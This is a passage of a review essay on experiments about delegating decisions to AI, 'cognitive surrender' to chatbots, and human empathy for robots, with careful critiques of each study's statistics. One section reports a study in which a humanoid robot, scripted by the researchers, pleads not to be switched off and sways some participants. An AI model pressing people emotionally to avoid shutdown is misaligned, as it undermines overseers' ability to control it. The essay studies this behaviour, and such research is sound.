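If distrust of machines were the main obstacle, people should have been more reluctant to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that much of what looks like algorithm aversion may be a general preference for making one's own decisions, and that organisations that want people to use algorithms more should address concerns about control as well as trust. Their result fits self-determination theory better than the idea that people resist machines for not being human. The hiring experiment is especially hard to reconcile with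 that idea, because judging job candidates is the kind of social task for which machines are supposed to seem too cold.

People may hesitate to delegate to another person because they don't want to burden them or look incompetent, and neither worry applies to a program. A greater willingness to delegate to an AI than to a person could therefore reflect these social concerns, which would make it a poor measure of how much people trust machines.

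People are also sometimes willing to give up control. TWI Kreuzlingen's *Trust in interactions with AI systems* describes an experiment in which people could choose between lotteries themselves or let an algorithm choose for them, much as an automated investment adviser might. Most were willing from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would choose, based on their earlier choices. This is surprising if people mainly want decisions to reflect their own wishes, since the second algorithm was designed to do that. Perhaps they preferred a rule they could understand. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not the main reason for the difference.

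Past results also affect whether people delegate. In RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm*, people played games in which they could cooperate with others or act selfishly, either making the moves themselves or delegating them to an AI. They were more willing to delegate again if it had paid better than playing for themselves, and less willing if it had paid worse. A fixed need for control would not explain this change.

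### A wish for control or overconfidence?

Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants knew that the delegates performed better, but they may still have been overconfident. A person can accept that a program beats most people at choosing job candidates and still expect to beat the program. Managers who overrate their own hiring decisions would delegate too rarely even if they did not care about control.

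*Knowing (Not) to Know* provides direct evidence that overconfidence reduces delegation. In its experiment, only some participants received an explanation of how an AI generally made its predictions. The explanation helped them judge their own ability more accurately, and they then delegated to the AI more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when people discovered that the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. An explanation can therefore increase delegation by changing how people judge their own ability, as well as by making a machine seem less opaque.

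Overconfidence can also lead people to delegate the wrong decisions. *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* describes an experiment in which people could classify images themselves or pass them to an AI. In theory, they could have outperformed every other arrangement by passing on the right images, but even those who tried to delegate well misjudged which ones were hard. The best results came when the AI decided which images to delegate. People who don't realise that a case is difficult see no reason to ask for help with it, even if they have no desire to keep control.

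However, overconfidence does not seem to explain everything. Freundt and colleagues found a preference for choosing that was separate from any expected benefit. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the size of the adjustment did not matter, as it should have if people adjusted a model's forecasts only because they thought they knew better. Overconfidence also cannot explain why Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's participants preferred the AI to the human, because a person's opinion of their own skill is the same whichever delegate is on offer. That preference must come from what they think or feel about the two delegates.

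Reactance may add to some people's wish for control. Gorny and colleagues used about 15,700 earlier decisions to train an AI to predict how much money a person would share with someone else. Some participants saw the prediction about themselves before they decided. Overall, seeing it did not make them significantly more likely to give an amount outside the predicted range. But people who generally react strongly to threats to their freedom did deviate, by sharing less. They still made the decision themselves, so the prediction alone may have felt like a threat to them.

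### Trading control for a better outcome

Schaap and Bosse measured how people weigh control against the quality of the result. In their first experiment, 211 adults in the UK imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income. They compared an algorithm with a human expert. Each offered an expected return of either 3 or 21 percent, and each either invested the money automatically or gave advice and left the final decision to the participant. Participants marked their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

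The average answer was 3.75, not reliably different from the neutral point of 4. Returns affected the choice far more than control did. The average was 4.97 when the algorithm offered 21 percent and 2.57 when it offered 3 percent. Giving participants the final say over the algorithm's investments raised the average only from 3.49 to 3.99. Returns and control had much the same effects on participants' answers about the human expert.

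In the second experiment, 210 people received a real pound to invest. Returns again had a large effect, but the researchers detected no effect of control. In the third, another 210 people imagined using a dating service in which a human or an algorithm would choose their date, with an accuracy of 75 or 95 percent. Control now mattered more than accuracy. The average preference for the algorithm was 4.36 if it left participants the final say and 2.66 if it did not, compared with 4.19 and 2.89 for high and low accuracy. Participants slightly preferred the human overall, with an average of 3.5. But when only the algorithm let them decide, the average was 5.55, so most were willing to give up the human to keep control.

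This suggests that people are less willing to give up control when a decision is personal. But the comparison between money and dating is not quite fair, because the benefits also differed in size. The better investment paid seven times as much as the worse one, while the better matchmaker was right 95 percent of the time instead of 75. People might have cared more about control over their investments if the returns had been 9 and 11 percent. The second experiment also put only one pound at stake, so it is weak evidence about pensions or mortgages.

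Participants also had to choose either the algorithm or the expert and could not invest the money or find a date themselves, so the experiments did not measure a control premium. They do show that people consider what an algorithm offers despite any aversion they have to algorithms. Whether the delegate was a machine had little or no effect.

### Moral decisions

If people believe that making moral decisions well requires feeling, they are likely to resist machines most in those decisions. According to *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), Bigman and Gray reported in 2018 that participants disliked machines making life-and-death decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the outcome was good. Bigman and Gray attributed this aversion to the belief that machines lack a complete mind, which can both think and feel. Keeping a human involved in the decision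 reduced the aversion.

Hüholt and Szech suspected that people would judge differently if they had to make the decision themselves. They offered people a choice between two real donations: $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria, or $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The malaria charity would receive the money unless the participant chose the other. The researchers paid out the donation for about one participant in ten. Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and half could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them. Anyone who delegated would not learn which charity received the donation.

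In the first experiment, with 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17 percent of those who could delegate to an AI did so, compared with only 6.75 percent of those who could delegate to another person. The second experiment used samples representative of Germany and the United States by age and gender, and brought the total number of participants to 5,639. This time 27.8 percent delegated to the AI and 18.3 percent to a human. The preference for the AI did not differ significantly between the two countries, or by age or gender.

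More than 70 percent of the people offered the AI kept the moral decision themselves, but the results show that this reluctance was not specific to machines. The AI had no obvious advantage, because participants knew nothing about its training or quality. Participants also weren't avoiding the human alternative out of consideration, since delegating gave the other person no extra work. Hüholt and Szech added a version that stated this explicitly, and the results were similar.

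Hüholt and Szech's findings may not contradict Bigman and Gray's either. Bigman and Gray's participants judged how others should make decisions, while Hüholt and Szech's could escape a difficult decision of their own. People's preferences can depend on their role, as Hüholt and Szech illustrate with research on self-driving cars. People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but would rather not ride in one. Also, the human delegate in the donation experiments was an unknown participant with no special expertise. People might have preferred a doctor or an experienced charity worker to the AI.

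Earlier research had found that people are more likely to pass a decision about someone else to another human when the options are bad. To test whether bad options also made delegation more likely in their first experiment, Hüholt and Szech told half the participants that they were deciding which of two donation vouchers to destroy. About as many delegated to the AI in this version as in the ordinary one, 16.2 percent compared with 17.7 percent. Delegation to a human rose from 4.5 to 9.0 percent, but the rise was not statistically significant. Both versions led to a donation, however, so nobody faced a real loss.

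### Shifting responsibility

Hüholt and Szech think that people use AI partly to avoid responsibility. They tested this in the second experiment by telling half the participants that the decision was hypothetical and that no donation would follow. People whose decision is real should feel more responsible for it, so more of them should delegate if they want to avoid responsibility.

| Available delegate | Delegated a real decision | Delegated a hypothetical decision |
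|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another participant | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Delegation to the AI rose by about 4 percentage points when the decision was real, but delegation to a human fell by about 5. If people had simply wanted to escape responsibility, both would have risen. Hüholt and Szech argue that people find it hard to justify handing a moral choice to another person who is no better qualified than they are, but can tell themselves that an AI will choose better because it works differently and they know little about it.

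If so, people should think more highly of an AI's moral judgement when they have something to gain from believing in it. On a five-point scale, participants who could delegate to the AI rated its moral judgement at 2.81 on average when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Participants who could only delegate to a human rated AI at 2.47 in both cases. Participants also saw slightly more capacity for feeling in AI when they could hand it a real decision, but no more capacity for planning. The mental abilities people see in a machine may depend partly on what they want to use it for. The differences are small, and even the highest average rating of the AI's moral judgement was below the middle of the scale.

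Participants' stated reasons are harder to interpret. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, compared with 4 percent of those who delegated to a human. Only 19 percent of those who chose the AI mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 44 percent of those who chose a human. Taken at face value, these answers suggest that people chose the AI because they thought it was good at the task, but Hüholt and Szech suggest that "a better decision" was often a justification people gave themselves. The percentages for human delegates are also imprecise, because only about 27 people chose one.

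In the second experiment, people who delegated rated their responsibility 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and the gap was another 0.24 points wider when the delegate was an AI. But the researchers could not tell whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

People can also delegate to avoid blame. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) describes a test of this in which participants solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whether their own performance or a delegate's would determine how much a third person earned. The machine performed as well as the people in the room, so participants had no reason to choose it for its skill. According to Hüholt and Szech, people whose decision to delegate turned out badly were punished less if they had delegated to a machine rather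 than a human. Delegating to a machine could therefore make sense for someone worried about their reputation, even if they don't think it will do better.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, found that many people saw an AI as capable of taking on moral responsibility. Those people delegated to it, pursued their own interests more assertively as a result, and felt less moral discomfort about doing so. However, Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Kirchkamp and Strobel that found no significant difference in how responsible people felt when they shared a decision with a machine rather than with another human.

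### Adopting an answer without deciding to delegate

In all these experiments, people knew when they were handing over a decision. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) examined what happens when nobody asks them to. Participants solved seven reasoning puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a racket and a ball cost $22 together, and the racket costs $20 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs $2, but it costs $1. Some participants could consult a chatbot on the same screen as much or as little as they liked before answering. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

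The first of the three experiments had 359 participants. Those with a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 93 percent of the time if it was right and 80 percent if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. People with one solved 71 percent when it was set to give correct answers and 32 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. People with a chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without one, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

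Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender," adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while still reasoning about the rest. Participants could reject any answer the chatbot gave, so formally they were only taking advice. But someone who copies an answer without checking it has in practice let the machine decide, perhaps without noticing.

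The 80 percent figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. Participants without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 46 to 32 percent better measures the harm. Following a wrong answer also does not prove that someone gave it no thought, since a person might check a persuasive explanation and miss the mistake.

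Following the chatbot could also have been reasonable, because participants did not know that the researchers had tampered with it, and people who have mostly received correct answers from chatbots have good reason to expect another. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*, that surrender can improve both accuracy and speed. He also said that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not show how people use AI in everyday life.

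Shaw and Nave go further and argue that AI now forms a third system of human thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential in today's decisions as the other two. The experiments show that a chatbot can strongly influence people's answers, but a simpler explanation could be that people treat it as a knowledgeable adviser. Comparing the chatbot with a human adviser who gave the same answers would help to separate the two explanations, as such a comparison did in the research on delegation.

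In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often, while those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed them less often. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less and did better on the puzzles where it was wrong. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle reduced accuracy, but people's answers still depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right. Across all three experiments, with 1,372 participants, including a small additional online group, the odds of a correct answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong.

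In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They gave half of the 450 participants 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in the other group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92 percent versus 88 percent). Unlike the people who lost faith in the admissions model after seeing it err, they became better at telling when to rely on the machine. Because they received both the money and the feedback, it is unclear which made the difference.

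## Laboratory studies of empathy for machines: brain, body and behaviour

Empathy can't be observed as directly as delegation, which shows in people's choices and earnings. Researchers infer it from signs such as sweating and hesitation, all of which can have other causes, so the strength of the evidence depends largely on which of those causes an experiment rules out.

### Watching someone hurt a machine

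Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and her colleagues at the University of Duisburg-Essen ran two early studies, which the International Communication Association described in *Humans feel empathy for robots* (2013). In the first, 40 people watched videos of someone treating a small dinosaur-shaped robot either affectionately or violently. Participants showed more physiological arousal during the violent video and felt worse after it. The robot's novelty cannot explain the difference, because the same robot appeared in both videos. But anger at the attacker, or a general dislike of watching violence, could also explain it.

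In the second study, 14 people lay in an fMRI scanner and watched videos of someone treating a human, the robot or an inanimate object in the same two ways, affectionately or violently. Affection toward the human and toward the robot produced similar activity in limbic structures, which are brain regions involved in emotion. The violent videos produced different activity for the two, which suggested more concern for the human. *A neurocognitive investigation of the impact of socialising with a robot* (Cross, Riddoch and colleagues, 2019) reports that violence against the person led to a stronger response in the right putamen, another region involved in processing emotion.

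EEG can separate brain responses that occur a fraction of a second apart. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) showed 15 students photographs of human and robot hands from a first-person viewpoint. Each painful picture, such as one of a knife cutting a finger, had a harmless match, such as one with the knife a short distance away. The researchers averaged about 100 trials of each kind to separate the brain's response to the pictures from its other electrical activity. They focused mainly on the P3, a wave that earlier studies had found to be larger when people see others in pain.

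In the earlier part of this wave, 350 to 500 milliseconds after the picture appeared, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones for human hands, but the difference was not significant for robot hands. In the later part, from 500 to 650 milliseconds, painful pictures produced a larger response for both kinds of hand. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to take a robot's perspective than a human's.

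The evidence for this difference is weak. An effect can be significant for humans and not for robots even if the two effects are almost the same size, because one may fall just inside the threshold for significance and the other just outside it. The test that matters compares the two effects directly:

(human painful − human harmless) − (robot painful − robot harmless)

Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that this difference was not statistically significant. If there were no real difference, a result at least as large would still occur about 8 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent cutoff. The robot hand was also larger than the human hand and had less contrast. The researchers argue that such visual differences should affect earlier stages of the brain's response, but they did not test this with matched pictures.

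When the students rated the pictures afterwards, the knife affected how much pain they saw in the human hand more than in the robot hand. The late part of the brain response showed no such difference. The robot hand had the same basic shape as a human hand, so people might respond differently to a machine without fingers.

People have a lifetime of experience with other humans and very little with robots, which could explain why a robot's apparent pain affects them less than a human's. To test this, Cross and colleagues scanned 26 students before and after they spent five days at home with Cozmo, a palm-sized robot that plays games and displays emotions. The students spent an average of 192 minutes with it. In the scanner, they watched videos in which Cozmo or a woman appeared to receive painful or pleasant electrical stimulation to the head. In the painful videos, the woman winced and clenched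 her teeth, while Cozmo made movements such as rolling rapidly backwards and raising its forklift-style arms.

The researchers used repetition suppression, in which a brain region responds less to something if it has just responded to the same thing. If seeing a human in pain weakens the response to a robot in pain immediately afterwards, the two responses probably rely on some of the same brain processes. Cross and colleagues predicted that this overlap would grow as the students got to know Cozmo, but it did not. The students also felt no closer to the robot. When asked how much they overlapped with it, as a person might with a friend, they gave a median answer of 3 out of 7 both times. They rated the robot's expressions of pain and pleasure as less intense than the woman's, with a median of 2.6 out of 5 for the robot and 3.9 for the woman.

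The result suggests that a few hours of play make little difference to people's empathy for robots, though a longer relationship might have a larger effect. It does not show that people feel nothing for robots, because the study tested whether empathy changed. The study also had no comparison group that was scanned twice without taking a robot home, so boredom with the repeated videos could have hidden a small increase in empathy.

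### Why similar brain activity does not show equal empathy

In *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of faces than earlier studies. They showed 39 students in Denver ten human and ten robot faces, either untouched or with a needle piercing the skin or casing. The students rated how much pain they thought each human or robot felt, from 1 to 5. As they did so, a cap shone near-infrared light through their foreheads to estimate changes in blood oxygen in the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, a method called functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS).

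The students rated the pierced faces as feeling more pain than the untouched ones, and human faces as feeling more pain than robot faces. The needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for humans and robots, so the students must have seen more pain in the human faces even when nothing was touching them. The gap between humans and robots may reflect how people read faces in general more than how they respond to injuries.

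Prefrontal activity did not differ significantly between human and robot faces, but this does not show that the students' brains responded with equal empathy to both. Activity also did not differ significantly between pierced and untouched faces, even when the faces were human. People clearly do respond to human pain, and because the method failed to detect that response, it could not show whether the response to robot pain was just as strong.

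The small sample is a further problem. Suppose that people really do respond slightly more to human pain, and that the average difference is 0.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between individuals. With 39 people, the expected value of the usual test statistic is:

0.2 × √39 ≈ 1.25

The statistic has to exceed about 2.02 to be significant, so a study of this size would detect the difference only about 23 percent of the time. It would detect a medium difference of 0.5 about 86 percent of the time. Chin and colleagues also measured activity at 20 places on the head, so they had to apply a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which made real differences even easier to miss. To show that two responses are equal, researchers would have to decide in advance how small a difference is negligible, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

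Responses may also have differed in parts of the brain that the cap did not cover, including the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies of empathy for pain had emphasised. Chin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others, which found that the temporoparietal junction, a region toward the back of the brain, responded distinctively to a humanoid robot's pain. The pictures may also have been too mild, because the faces kept a neutral expression despite the needle.

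Chin and colleagues found links with one personality trait, a tendency to become distressed when others suffer, at two of the 20 places. At one, students with more of this trait showed more activity for pierced faces and less for untouched ones, whether the faces were human or robotic. At the other, they responded more strongly to human pain only, and in only one of the two blood-oxygen signals. The researchers tested four personality scales separately, which increases the risk of a chance result. Even if the links are real, this scale measures people's own anxiety and unease, so it may have picked out students who found the needle hard to look at, whether or not they felt concern for the face.

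Even a larger study with a clear result could not identify a feeling from brain activity alone. Cross and colleagues located the regions they studied by showing each participant an animated film with painful scenes, such as an alligator biting the main character. Scientists often call these regions the "pain matrix," but some researchers think the regions help people notice any striking event, whether or not anyone is in pain.

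An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a region becomes active in 80 percent of the moments when someone feels empathy and in 50 percent of the moments when they do not. If a scientist considers empathy and its absence equally likely to begin with, the probability of empathy once the region becomes active is:

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62

Seeing the activity raises the probability only from 50 to 62 percent. The evidence would be stronger if the region rarely responded to anything else, or if people who showed more activity there did more to protect the robot.

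### Shocking a robot or a virtual person

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give a stranger an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, and to increase the voltage each time. The stranger was an actor who received no shocks. In one version, 65 percent of participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the actor's screams, though almost all showed signs of distress.

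Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, repeated the version of this experiment in which the learner is close to the participant, but used a robot as the learner. The robot shook its arms harder as the voltage rose and protested with lines such as "My circuits cannot handle the voltage." If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them up to three times to continue. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but all 20 went on to 450 volts, compared with 40 percent in Milgram's original version.

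This suggests that people are less reluctant to hurt a robot than a human, but Bartneck and Hu did not test a human learner themselves. They compared students and staff at a Dutch technical university with Milgram's participants, who had faced a different experimenter decades earlier. Because everyone reached the maximum voltage, it is impossible to tell from the voltage whether some participants were more reluctant than others. Participants who disliked giving the shocks may also have assumed that the university would not let them ruin its robot.

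*A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (Slater, Antley and colleagues, 2006) used a computer-generated woman in a virtual room as the learner, and all 34 participants knew that she was not real. Twenty-three of them saw and heard her as she grew increasingly uncomfortable, protested that she had never agreed to this, and eventually slumped forward. The other 11 saw her only briefly at the start and then received her answers as text, without protests. The experimenter told participants who hesitated that it was best to continue but that they could stop whenever they wanted.

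| | Saw and heard the woman (23 people) | Received text only (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave all 20 shocks | 17 | 11 |
| Wanted to stop at some point | 12 | 1 |
| Heart rate before the test (beats per minute) | 70 | 78 |
| Heart rate early in the test | 74 | 82 |
| Heart rate late in the test | 78 | 79 |
| Median wait after she failed to answer question 28 | 23 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Repeated question 28 | 8 | 0 |

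Participants who could see the woman also had higher skin conductance around the time of the shocks, especially the later ones. Both groups turned the same dial, pressed the same button and heard the same buzz, so these cannot explain the difference. A belief that someone was really suffering cannot explain it either. Five of the 12 participants who saw the woman and wanted to stop said they knew Milgram's work well, so this knowledge might have influenced some people, but it had no significant effect on whether participants wanted to stop.

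Slater and colleagues point out that a violent film can also make people's hearts race, so they put more weight on what participants did for the woman. Two participants emphasised the correct answers as they read them out, to help her. Many waited a long time when she fell silent, although the instructions said to treat silence as a wrong answer. Waiting could also be a conversational habit, since people give each other time to reply. Emphasising the correct answers is harder to explain without some concern for her, but only two people did it.

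The experiment cannot show whether the woman's appearance, voice or protests mattered most, because the text-only group had none of them. Some participants also said their bad feelings came from wondering "what if it were real?", so they may have been feeling for an imagined human more than for the figure on the screen. Some people may need very little prompting to see suffering. When the researchers tried out a version in which the woman showed no discomfort, one of the three participants thought he saw some anyway.

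Six of the 23 people who saw the virtual woman stopped early, while none of the 20 who shocked Bartneck and Hu's robot did. Slater's participants were under less pressure to continue, so this difference does not show that virtual people attract more sympathy than robots. Milgram's deception would now be unethical, so researchers can use robots and virtual figures for such experiments instead. However, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* quotes a critic who considered Slater's version "capable of traumatizing its subject."

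### Switching off a robot that objects

In a 2007 experiment by Bartneck and others, participants played a game with a cat-like robot, and the experimenter then told them to switch it off. They learned that this would permanently erase its memories and personality. WGBH's *No Mercy for Robots* (2013) describes a visible moral struggle in videos of the experiment. Participants hesitated three times as long if the robot had made intelligent and agreeable suggestions during the game. However, they may have been reluctant to waste something more useful.

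Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching…?*, removed both the pressure and the permanent loss. Their 85 participants, nearly all students in Germany, planned a week's activities and played a question game with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker from outside the room that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half the participants, the robot then begged them not to and said it was afraid of the dark.

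Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not. Both groups had the same kind of robot and were equally free to leave it on, so neither its price nor an order can explain the difference. But people may have complied with the plea out of politeness, as they might with any request. The researchers asked the 14 people who left the robot on why they had done so. Eight said they felt sorry for it, and six said they did not want to act against its will. Two were afraid of doing something wrong, and two wondered whether they could continue the interaction. By their own account, at most eight of the 43 people who heard the plea (about 19 percent) spared the robot out of pity. Some of the others may have felt sorry for it but switched it off anyway, because not everyone understood the announcement as a free choice.

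Among people who switched the robot off, those who heard the plea took an average of 10 seconds to try, compared with 4.7 seconds for the rest. But the delay seems to reflect surprise as well as sympathy. In half of the sessions, the robot had joked and talked about itself, including its love of pizza, while in the others it had been businesslike. The researchers expected people to hesitate most over the friendly robot, but when the robot objected, people took 14.4 seconds to switch off the businesslike one and only 6.2 seconds to switch off the friendly one. A sudden plea from a robot that had never mentioned feelings probably confused people. People who were enthusiastic about technology also waited longer after a plea, perhaps because they were curious what the robot would do next.

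Participants liked the friendly robot more, and those who liked it more reported more stress after the decision. But friendliness did not significantly affect whether they switched it off. Similarly, in Hromatko and colleagues' study of a pleading home robot, more empathetic people expected to feel more discomfort but were no less willing to deactivate it.

### Stories, compassion and the price of a robot

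Striking a robot does more obvious damage than switching it off, so concern about its value is harder to rule out. In Bartneck and Hu's second experiment, 25 students used a flashlight to guide a small crawling robot, and the experimenter then gave them a hammer and told them to "kill" it. The researchers had adjusted the robot's light sensors so that it followed the light well for some students, and had made it clumsy for others. According to Darling and colleagues, students hit the more intelligent robot fewer times.

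The students may have pitied the clever robot more, or may have thought smashing it was a greater waste. The number of blows is also an uncertain measure of reluctance, because participants had to keep hitting the robot until it stopped moving and its lights went out. A few hard blows could have stopped it as well as many light ones. The researchers had planned to time the students' hesitation, but a camera fault left most of the videos without sound.

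Darling and colleagues' experiment with the Hexbug toy addressed the problem of value more directly. People hesitated for an average of 3.5 seconds before striking the toy if they had read no story, 5.4 seconds if they had read a story in which it was called Frank, liked to play and had a favourite colour, and 6.1 seconds if they had read a more impersonal story about its adventures around the laboratory. Compassionate people responded more strongly to the stories. If the stories had worked by making the toy seem more valuable, they should have made everyone more careful, not compassionate people in particular.

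Among people who saw the toy lying still, compassion was linked to longer hesitation only in those who had read a story (a correlation of 0.37, compared with −0.12 in those who had not). This is better evidence of empathy than the delay alone. People were probably not very worried about the cost of the toy, which was cheap enough for the researchers to give one to each participant. Compassionate people might be more careful with other people's belongings, but that would not easily explain why the link appeared only after a story.

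The effect of the stories themselves is less certain. Both differences only just reached significance in one-sided tests, which assume that a story can only lengthen hesitation. The effect was also concentrated among people who saw a motionless toy. They hesitated for 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 without one. When the toy moved, the times were 5.1 and 4.4 seconds, and the difference was not significant. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked the toy's insect-like movements, or that the simple toy did not live up to the character in the story.

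Morgante and colleagues describe another experiment with stories, in which 220 people encountered a robot that failed to complete a task. People felt more empathy and were more willing to help when the robot told a sad story. Nobody had to damage the robot, so the result does not depend on reluctance to break it. But such studies are rare. Of the 484 articles Morgante and colleagues found in their search on empathy and robots, only 11 met their criteria, which included a psychological measure of empathy.

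Participants in the striking experiments were also following instructions, which may have hidden some of their sympathy. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018), in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse*, avoided this problem by having participants watch someone else mistreat a robot and leaving them free to intervene. Some did, for a wide range of reasons. Participants reported more personal distress when the robot briefly shut down after the abuse than when it reacted emotionally or did not react at all. If they had mainly been responding to signs of feeling, the emotional reaction should have upset them most. They may have been concerned about the equipment and feared that the robot was broken, or a sudden silence may have seemed more serious than a complaint.

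### How harm changes the mind people see in a robot

Harm may also make a machine seem more able to suffer, as in the studies of digital avatars that Pauketat and colleagues cite. Psychologists call this the "harm-made mind." It follows from the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that people understand a moral act as involving one party who acts and another who is helped or hurt. When someone attacks a robot, people may automatically see the robot as the victim, and so as able to feel pain.

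Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ran two online experiments with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a robot called George, which could detect and show emotions in some versions but not in others. They then read either that a Dr. Richardson regularly oiled George's circuits or that he regularly stabbed a scalpel into its sensors. They rated how far they agreed that George could feel pain, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

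| | Average pain rating if Richardson stabbed George | Average pain rating if he oiled it |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, George shows emotions | 2.95 | 2.61 |
| First experiment, George shows no emotions | 2.09 | 1.84 |
| Second experiment, George shows emotions | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Second experiment, George shows no emotions | 1.57 | 1.34 |

Harm raised the ratings slightly in every case, but all the averages were well below the midpoint of 4. Most participants still disagreed that George could feel pain, and the attack mainly made them less certain. They only read about George, so they had no equipment to break or experimenter to obey. The researchers found no good evidence that the attack had a larger effect when George could show emotions.

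Participants also rated George on 18 other mental capacities, such as fear and planning. An earlier study had found that intentional harm increased the amount of mind people saw in a robot overall. Wieringa and colleagues found no such increase. To see why, they split the effect of harm into the part that went through the pain ratings and the part that remained. In points on the seven-point scale, the results were:

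- first experiment: 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05
- second experiment: 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01

The positive numbers mean that people who read about the attack saw more capacity for pain in George, and that those who saw more capacity for pain also tended to see more mind in general. The negative numbers mean that among people who gave the same pain rating, those who had read about the attack saw less mind. This difference was mainly in George's perceived ability to feel, and the effect on perceived ability to plan and act was not significant. The positive and negative effects almost cancelled out. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that harm makes people see a robot as both more human and less human.

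They suggest three reasons for the negative part. People might deny that the robot has a mind in order to justify the harm, as some people do with animals they eat. They might react automatically to the attack and then remind themselves that George is a machine. Or they might find a robot with feelings eerie and deny its mind to feel more at ease.

The result also has a statistical explanation that does not require anyone to deny George a mind. Some people are more inclined than others to see minds in machines. A participant who gave a pain rating of 3 when Richardson oiled the robot was probably one of them. A participant who gave a 3 after the stabbing might normally have given a 2, and would also tend to see less mind in George in other respects. Comparing these two people would make harm appear to reduce mind perception even if it had no such effect. The experiments randomly assigned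 the attack but could not randomly assign the pain ratings, so splitting the effect into two parts is less reliable than comparing the groups. The evidence that harm slightly increases perceived pain is therefore stronger than the evidence that it also dehumanises robots.

The attack had a much larger effect on how participants saw Richardson. They considered him far less kind and helpful in general if he had stabbed the robot. But the stories also gave him bad motives (envy of the robot's creator in the first experiment and boredom in the second), which could have lowered their opinion of him whatever he had attacked.

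In *The morality of abusing a robot*, Bartneck and Keijsers (2020) showed participants 16 videos of the same violent acts against a human and a robot, and asked them to rate how morally acceptable each act was. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two victims. As with Chin's brain measurements, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that people judged the acts equally. People may also condemn an attack on a robot because of what it suggests about the attacker, without believing that the robot suffered or feeling sorry for it.

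## Experiments that change what people believe about a machine's mind

Researchers randomly assign people to receive different descriptions of the same machine, then compare their attitudes. They do this to test whether fear of machine control and sympathy for machines share a cause, or whether fear depends on how independent a machine seems and sympathy depends on how much it seems to feel.

### Four versions of an assistant called Corion

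Pauketat and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 US adults and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about Corion, a fictional "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information. The description gave seven facts about Corion's abilities and one incident, in which a cool breeze cools the room. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind and heat instead, while in the version without autonomy it stays off until someone needs another calculation. In the sentient version, Corion feels "intense pleasure" at the breeze and remains content long afterwards, while in the version without sentience it feels nothing.

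All participants then read that Corion was blamed for a mistake at work and had to work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. They rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind in general from 0 to 100. On seven-point scales, they also rated statements about AI as a whole, including how people should treat it ("Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect"), whether considerations of fairness apply to it, whether it may harm people, and whether to ban some advanced kinds.

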